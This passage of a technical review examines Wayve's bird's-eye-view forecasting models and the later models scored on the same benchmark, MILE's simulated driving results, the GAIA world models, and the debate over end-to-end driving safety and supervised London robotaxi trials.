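The method can learn alternative futures only if the network represents similar scenes in similar ways. To check this, the team compressed the scene representations from the nuScenes validation set with principal component analysis and sorted them into clusters. Scenes in the same cluster looked alike to a human viewer. Separate clusters contained cars approaching an intersection, following another vehicle, driving on an open road, stuck in traffic or turning right at an intersection.

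The clusters make it plausible that the network treats similar scenes alike, but this evidence is limited because a clustering algorithm returns groups for any data and the published examples are a selection. The clusters do not show that the model learned the right probabilities, because the team did not compare how often each outcome occurred within a cluster with how often it appeared in the model's samples.

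### What FIERY leaves out

FIERY forecasts only vehicles, so pedestrians do not appear on its map. Training it also requires people to draw 3D boxes around vehicles, and the team projected these boxes onto the ground to make labels. The 2020 model got its labels automatically from other networks, so it could learn from any video Wayve recorded. FIERY's labels are more accurate but harder to collect in large quantities.

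The map reaches 50 metres ahead, which a car at 30 metres a second covers in 1.7 seconds. When the team extended the forecasts to eight seconds, accuracy fell and then levelled off beyond six. They point out that some vehicles in the later frames may not have been visible in the past ones. Accuracy probably levelled off because parked cars are as easy to forecast at eight seconds as at six. In the reproduction by Akan and Güney, near VPQ dropped from 50.5 at two seconds to 40.6 at four and 36.6 at six.

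FIERY was also slow on the hardware of the time. Akan and Güney measured 0.64 seconds per example, long enough for a car moving at 30 metres a second to travel 19 metres.

### Later models on the same benchmark

Akan and Güney's model, StretchBEV, draws a new latent code at every time step and every location on the map. It scored 46.0 near and 29.0 far, below FIERY. At six seconds, where new codes should help most, its VPQ was nearly the same as FIERY's: 36.4 near and 21.0 far, against 36.6 and 20.9. A second version reached 53.0 and 47.5, but it uses the true labels of past frames when it runs, which a car on the road doesn't have.

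In *BEVerse*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2022) objected that one code shared by every cell cannot represent the separate uncertainties of many vehicles. They gave each cell its own code, although training had failed when Akan and Güney made the same change to FIERY. The drawback is that a single draw no longer determines what both drivers do at a narrow gap, though later layers can still coordinate neighbouring cells.

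BEVerse's larger version scored a near VPQ of 54.3 and a far VPQ of 36.1, but little of that came from the separate codes. In the ablation by Zhang and colleagues, the codes raised near VPQ from 50.9 to 51.0 and far VPQ from 31.0 to 32.0. Training the model to detect objects and map the road at the same time raised far VPQ to 33.3, and larger images with a larger image network raised it to 36.1. Randomly scaling, rotating and flipping the training data had a larger effect than any of these changes, since the smaller version's far VPQ fell from 33.3 to 27.2 without it.

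Li, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *PowerBEV*, dropped random codes. Their model outputs only a segmentation and a backward flow, which points from each vehicle cell to where the centre of that vehicle was one step earlier. Each cell takes its identity from the place it points to, so one wrong flow vector does not make the model lose track of the whole car. PowerBEV scored 55.5 near and 33.8 far.

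They also found errors in FIERY's labels. The original code converts vehicle positions between coordinate systems on a grid of cells, and the rounding makes even parked cars appear to jitter. With corrected labels, their rerun of FIERY scored 48.2 near the car and 30.9 far away. When they added PowerBEV's outputs and tracking to FIERY and left the rest of the model unchanged, the scores rose to 56.4 and 32.4, better than PowerBEV near the car but worse far away. Most of PowerBEV's advantage near the car therefore came from better tracking and did not require dropping the codes.

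The model in *FipTR* (Gui, Huang and colleagues, 2024) has the highest scores here and also has no random code. It assigns a learned *query* to each vehicle, and the query outputs that vehicle's outline at every step, so the model doesn't need to group or match anything afterwards.

| Model | Random latent code | VPQ near | VPQ far |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIERY (2021) | One for the whole scene | 50.2 | 29.9 |
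| StretchBEV (2022) | One per location and time step | 46.0 | 29.0 |
| BEVerse, larger version (2022) | One per location | 54.3 | 36.1 |
| PowerBEV (2023) | None | 55.5 | 33.8 |
| FipTR, best version (2024) | None | 58.0 | 39.5 |

The models differ in image size, image network and training data, so small gaps between their scores mean little. The survey *To New Beginnings* (2025) compared four models on far VPQ and ranked BEVerse and *TBP-Former* (2023), another transformer model, above PowerBEV and FIERY. It concluded that the figures show progress "without supporting a strict ordering".

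Random codes remain in use elsewhere. *VLM-E2E* (2025), a driving model, samples from the future distribution in training and the present distribution when it runs, as FIERY does. *Variational Inference for Bird's Eye View Segmentation in Autonomous Driving* (2026) also uses variational inference, the family of methods behind FIERY's two distributions. Other recent work, such as *ForecastOcc* (2026), has moved to the related task of forecasting which parts of the space around the car will be occupied, and by what kind of object.

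FipTR's lead is weak evidence against forecasting several futures, because VPQ compares one forecast with one recording. Suppose a car goes straight on 60% of the time and turns left 40% of the time. A model that always forecasts "straight on" is right 60% of the time, while a model that samples the two outcomes with the right probabilities is right only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). A team that wants a high VPQ should therefore forecast only the most likely outcome, even if a planner would be safer with a forecast that included the left turn. BEVerse, PowerBEV and FipTR were all scored on IoU and VPQ alone, and neither metric measures whether a model gave any probability to the outcome that didn't happen.

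## Whether better prediction has led to safer driving

Neither the 2020 model nor FIERY takes the car's planned action as an input, so neither can forecast how other people would respond to it. Suppose a self-driving car needs to merge into slow traffic. The driver alongside makes room 90% of the time if the car starts to move in, but only 5% of the time if it waits. If human drivers moved in at 30% of the merges in the training recordings, a forecast that ignores the action puts the chance of a gap at 0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × 5%, or about 31%. A planner that requires an 80% chance would wait at every merge. With the action as an input, the forecast is 90% for moving in and 5% for waiting, and the planner can compare the two.

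With the extra input, a network trained on recordings may overestimate how often other drivers will yield when the car moves in, and open-loop tests can't reveal the mistake. Human drivers often move in because they have already seen the other driver slow down, but the network may learn that moving in makes people yield.

### MILE joins prediction to driving

In *Model-Based Imitation Learning for Urban Driving* (2022), Hu, Corrado, Kendall and six colleagues combined a forecasting model and a driving policy in one network, called MILE, and had it drive in a simulator.

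MILE converts the front camera's image into a bird's-eye view much as FIERY does, then compresses it into a short list of numbers, to which it adds the car's speed and a small route map. It keeps a memory $h$ of what has happened so far and a latent code $s$ of 512 numbers for the current state of the scene. To forecast, it repeats three steps, each covering a fifth of a second:

$$a_t = \pi(h_t, s_t), \qquad h_{t+1} = f(h_t, s_t), \qquad s_{t+1} \sim p(s \mid h_{t+1}, a_t)$$

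The policy $\pi$ chooses an acceleration and a steering angle, $f$ updates the memory, and the model draws the next code from a Gaussian that depends on the chosen action. When a new camera image arrives, the model instead uses a second Gaussian that also depends on the image. During training, a KL term moves the first Gaussian towards the second, so the two correspond roughly to the present and future distributions in the earlier models.

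Unlike the 2020 policy, MILE's policy receives the latent code, but it still outputs a single action directly. At the merge, MILE could forecast the results of its chosen action, but it does not simulate both actions and pick the better one. Choosing that way would require a method for scoring outcomes, and Hu and colleagues left open how to learn one from recorded driving.

MILE learned to drive in CARLA, an open-source simulator, from 32 hours of driving by a software agent that could read the simulator's true map of the scene. In testing, MILE drove ten routes, three times each, in a town and weather that were not in its training data. CARLA's *driving score* combines the percentage of the route completed with an infraction score, which starts at 100 and falls with every collision or red light run. The table compares MILE with three earlier systems and with the agent it copied.

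| Driver | Driving score | Route completed | Infraction score |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransFuser | 31.0 | 47.5 | 76.8 |
| Roach | 41.6 | 96.4 | 43.3 |
| LAV | 46.5 | 69.8 | 73.4 |
| MILE | 61.1 | 97.4 | 63.0 |
| Agent that MILE copied | 88.4 | 97.6 | 90.5 |

MILE's driving score is 31% higher than that of LAV, the best earlier system, even though LAV also uses a laser scanner. MILE's infraction score, where higher is better, is below LAV's and TransFuser's, although Hu and colleagues wrote that MILE was better on all metrics. But LAV and TransFuser often stopped partway through a route, so they had less distance in which to commit infractions. If infractions build up steadily with distance, LAV would score about 64 over a full route and MILE about 62. This rough estimate suggests that MILE drove no more safely than LAV, though it finished more routes. MILE hit another vehicle about once every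 4 kilometres, on routes with deliberately staged hazards.

### What forecasting and the bird's-eye view added

Hu and colleagues also tested versions of MILE with parts removed. Besides the driving score, they measured a reward that penalises drifting from the centre of the lane, driving at the wrong speed and committing infractions.

| Version | Driving score | Infraction score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
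| Single image, no forecasting | 59.6 | 64.7 | 6,630 |
| No KL term | 63.3 | 68.7 | 6,084 |
| No conversion to bird's-eye view | 63.0 | 69.1 | 4,564 |
| No bird's-eye-view segmentation in training | 55.0 | 60.9 | 7,183 |
| Full MILE | 61.1 | 63.0 | 7,621 |

Converting the image to a bird's-eye view raised the reward by two thirds, which suggests smoother driving, but it did not raise the driving score. Training the network to label the bird's-eye view raised the driving score by 6 points. The conversion mattered more in the single-image version, where removing it lowered the driving score from 59.6 to 51.8.

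Forecasting had less effect on safety. The single-image version has no world model, yet its driving score was only 1.5 points lower than full MILE's, which is less than the variation of about 3 points between runs. Its infraction score was slightly better. Removing the KL term, which trains the model to forecast, lowered the reward but raised the driving and infraction scores. Image resolution made a much larger difference. When the team halved the height and width of the images, the infraction score fell from 63.0 to 44.4, and the car ran 0.99 red lights per kilometre instead of 0.13.

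These results fit the open-loop results from 2020, when forecasting helped a policy copy human steering and speed. In MILE, forecasting led to driving that scored higher on the reward, but there is no sign that it prevented collisions.

The team also had MILE drive on its own forecasts, ignoring the camera for part of every two seconds. It could do this for up to 30% of the time, or 0.6 seconds in every two, without a significant drop in driving score. Over such a short time, a car's motion depends mostly on its current speed and direction, so the test is weak evidence that MILE can forecast whether another driver will yield. CARLA's software also controls the other cars, so MILE could not learn how real drivers respond.

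### From forecasting inside the car to simulating the road

Wayve's next world models, the GAIA series, generate video. *GAIA-1* (2023) describes a model that continues a driving video and lets the user control the ego-vehicle's motion and parts of the scene. Other road users in the video react to the ego-vehicle, so in principle the user could generate the merge twice, once with the car moving in and once with it waiting. The model could also generate video of the car driving off the road, which was not in its training data.

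*GAIA-2* (2025) extended this to several cameras at once and to roads in Britain, the United States and Germany. It can also take a driving model's internal representation of a scene as input. James (2025), in *Wayve's GAIA-3 generative world model now available for autonomous driving validation*, reports that GAIA-3, which Wayve launched in December 2025, has 15 billion parameters, twice as many as GAIA-2, and was trained on ten times as much data. GAIA-3 can alter a scene to make it dangerous, or show the same scene as a different car's cameras would record it.

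The main published uses of GAIA are training and testing. When GAIA-1 came out, Kendall told ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International that its videos were suited to "research, training and validation". Wayve built GAIA-3 mainly for evaluation. None of these accounts describes a car running GAIA as it drives, and Kendall has called such models very compute-intensive.

Simulation is attractive because dangerous events are rare. In the United States, a crash happens about once every 535,000 miles, and only 0.064% of crashes involve a tree, according to figures in ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International. At those rates, a fleet would drive about 840 million miles for each collision with a tree, while a world model can generate as many of these collisions as a developer wants. Wayve's competitor Waymo (2026) also simulates rare and complex situations with its own world model.

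However, the simulated people have to behave like real ones. If real drivers let a merging car in 60% of the time but simulated drivers do so 90% of the time, a driving system that pushes into gaps would do well in simulation and badly on the road. Realistic images would not reveal this error. The tests of the 2020 model and FIERY had the same weakness, because they did not establish whether possible futures appeared in the predictions as often as they would in real traffic.

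Wayve says early studies show that test results in GAIA-3 closely match those from real driving, and that the model has cut the rate of rejected synthetic tests fivefold. James's article gives no figures for how closely the results match. Wayve is working with the University of Warwick on DriveSafeSim, a government-funded project to check whether such models are valid for safety testing. That question is open across the field. The survey *World Models* (2026) asks how much realistic video improves planning, if at all, and Stanford HAI's *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era* concludes that no existing benchmark is adequate for judging world models in safety-critical use.

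### Kendall's case for world models

In 2017, Kendall argued that a car should measure its own uncertainty. In *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, a November 2025 interview with Sequoia Capital, he placed more emphasis on reasoning, which he said a world model expresses well in the physical world. A car encounters something new on every drive, so it has to work out what will happen next in situations missing from its training data.

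Kendall traced the idea back to 2018, when Wayve put its first world model on the road. The network had 100,000 parameters and simulated images of the road that were only 30 by 3 pixels. Wayve used it as a simulator to train a driving policy.

Kendall gave two examples of behaviour he attributes to world models. At turns with a blocked view, the car he and his interviewers had just ridden in edged forward until its view was clear, then completed the turn. In London fog, Wayve's cars slow down. He called this behaviour emergent, meaning nobody wrote a rule for it. He also said that driving in central London, Tokyo or San Francisco requires the ability to "predict and reason about other folks around you", for example to get past double-parked vehicles without holding up traffic.

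The interviewers saw the car edge forward too, so there is little reason to doubt the behaviour, but its cause is less certain. Human drivers also creep out at blind turns and slow down in fog, and a network that copies them could learn to do both without forecasting anything. To test whether the world model is responsible, Wayve would have to train two versions on the same driving data, one with the world model and one without, and compare them at blind turns. Kendall did not describe such a test. He said Wayve's safety measurements were almost uniform across the countries where it drives, but he gave no numbers.

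When asked which research breakthroughs were still needed, Kendall began with measurement: how to quantify what these systems do, catch regressions quickly and build a simulator that matches the real world. He also said there were "loads" of rare situations that Wayve's cars find hard.

He also did not say whether the car compares several possible futures before it acts, or mention FIERY or MILE. A Reuters report from July 2026, republished in Claims Journal as *Wayve Courts Automakers With AI Driving System That Learns Like Humans* (2026), says that Wayve's system produces a "safety map" of the unfolding traffic and identifies safe paths through it. This sounds like FIERY's map, but the report does not connect the two.

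### The dispute over end-to-end safety

Reuters also reported a disagreement between Wayve and Waymo over end-to-end learning. Both companies use it, but Waymo combines it with hand-written rules and detailed maps, and told Reuters that "end-to-end models aren't enough to guarantee safety at scale."

An advantage of written rules is that engineers can check them. A rule against entering a junction on red applies whatever the learned planner outputs, although it still depends on the perception system detecting the light. Waymo also has experience selling rides to the public in about a dozen cities, but its record is evidence for the whole system and is not enough to determine how much of the safety comes from the rules.

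Vijay Badrinarayanan, Wayve's vice president of AI and a co-author of *FIERY*, replied that the safety logic of a pre-programmed system "becomes brittle" in situations its programmers did not expect. He said human drivers stay safe by becoming more cautious when they do not know what will happen next. Kendall went further, telling Sequoia Capital that hybrids of rules and learning often get "the worst of both worlds", or just add cost and complexity.

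Badrinarayanan's argument is strongest for rare events, where rules are hardest to write. But the argument depends on a learned system recognising when a situation is unfamiliar, which requires an estimate of epistemic uncertainty. Neither the 2020 model nor FIERY produces one. Wayve may have solved this in its current product, but the Reuters report and the interview do not explain how.

Nissan plans to use Wayve's system in its Elgrand van in Japan in the year ending March 2028. Its technology chief, Eiichi Akashi, called the system the "most advanced" but said it was "difficult to peer into it and see how it makes decisions". Kendall thinks it is naive to expect an intelligent machine to be so transparent that a single line of code explains each action. He suggests that engineers or regulators could question the system in ordinary language, which Wayve has demonstrated with a model called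 Lingo. The answers could help with diagnosis, but they are also outputs of a network, so someone would still have to check that they match the actual cause of the car's action.

The two academics Reuters interviewed did not side fully with either company. Siddartha Khastgir, a professor of safe autonomy at the University of Warwick, Wayve's partner in DriveSafeSim, expects end-to-end systems to be faster to develop and deploy, but said, "I wouldn't say that one technology is safer than the other." Phil Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University said Wayve's way of handling unusual situations is one approach and others may also work. He expects safe driverless deployment across the United States to take at least a decade and probably to need further innovation.

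### What Wayve's cars do on public roads

Wayve and Uber began carrying passengers in London on 3 September 2026, with a licensed driver behind the wheel ready to intervene. Transport for London approved up to 15 cars for a one-year supervised trial, Nordqvist (2026) reports in *Uber and Wayve begin supervised autonomous rides in London*. The cars can go anywhere in the city except its airports. According to Popa (2026) in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*, Britain opened a legal route to driverless taxis in May, but Wayve's cars have private hire licences, which require a human driver.

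The agreement with Mercedes-Benz, signed later that month, covers driver assistance in towns and on motorways. The human driver stays responsible, as Popa (2026) notes in *Mercedes-Benz is putting a British AI driver into its production cars*. Mercedes already sells a different system, Drive Pilot, that lets the driver look away from the road in some motorway conditions at up to 95 km/h.

Wayve does not appear to have published crash or intervention rates for the London service. Even a crash-free record would be weak evidence of safety at this scale. If all 15 cars drove 100 miles every day for a year, they would cover about 550,000 miles, in which average American drivers would have about one crash. To show with 95% confidence that its crash rate was below that average, the fleet would need to drive about 1.6 million miles without a crash, which would take nearly three years at that pace.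 The record would also leave out crashes that the safety driver prevented. Intervention data would help, particularly if Wayve reconstructed what each car would have done had the driver not taken over.
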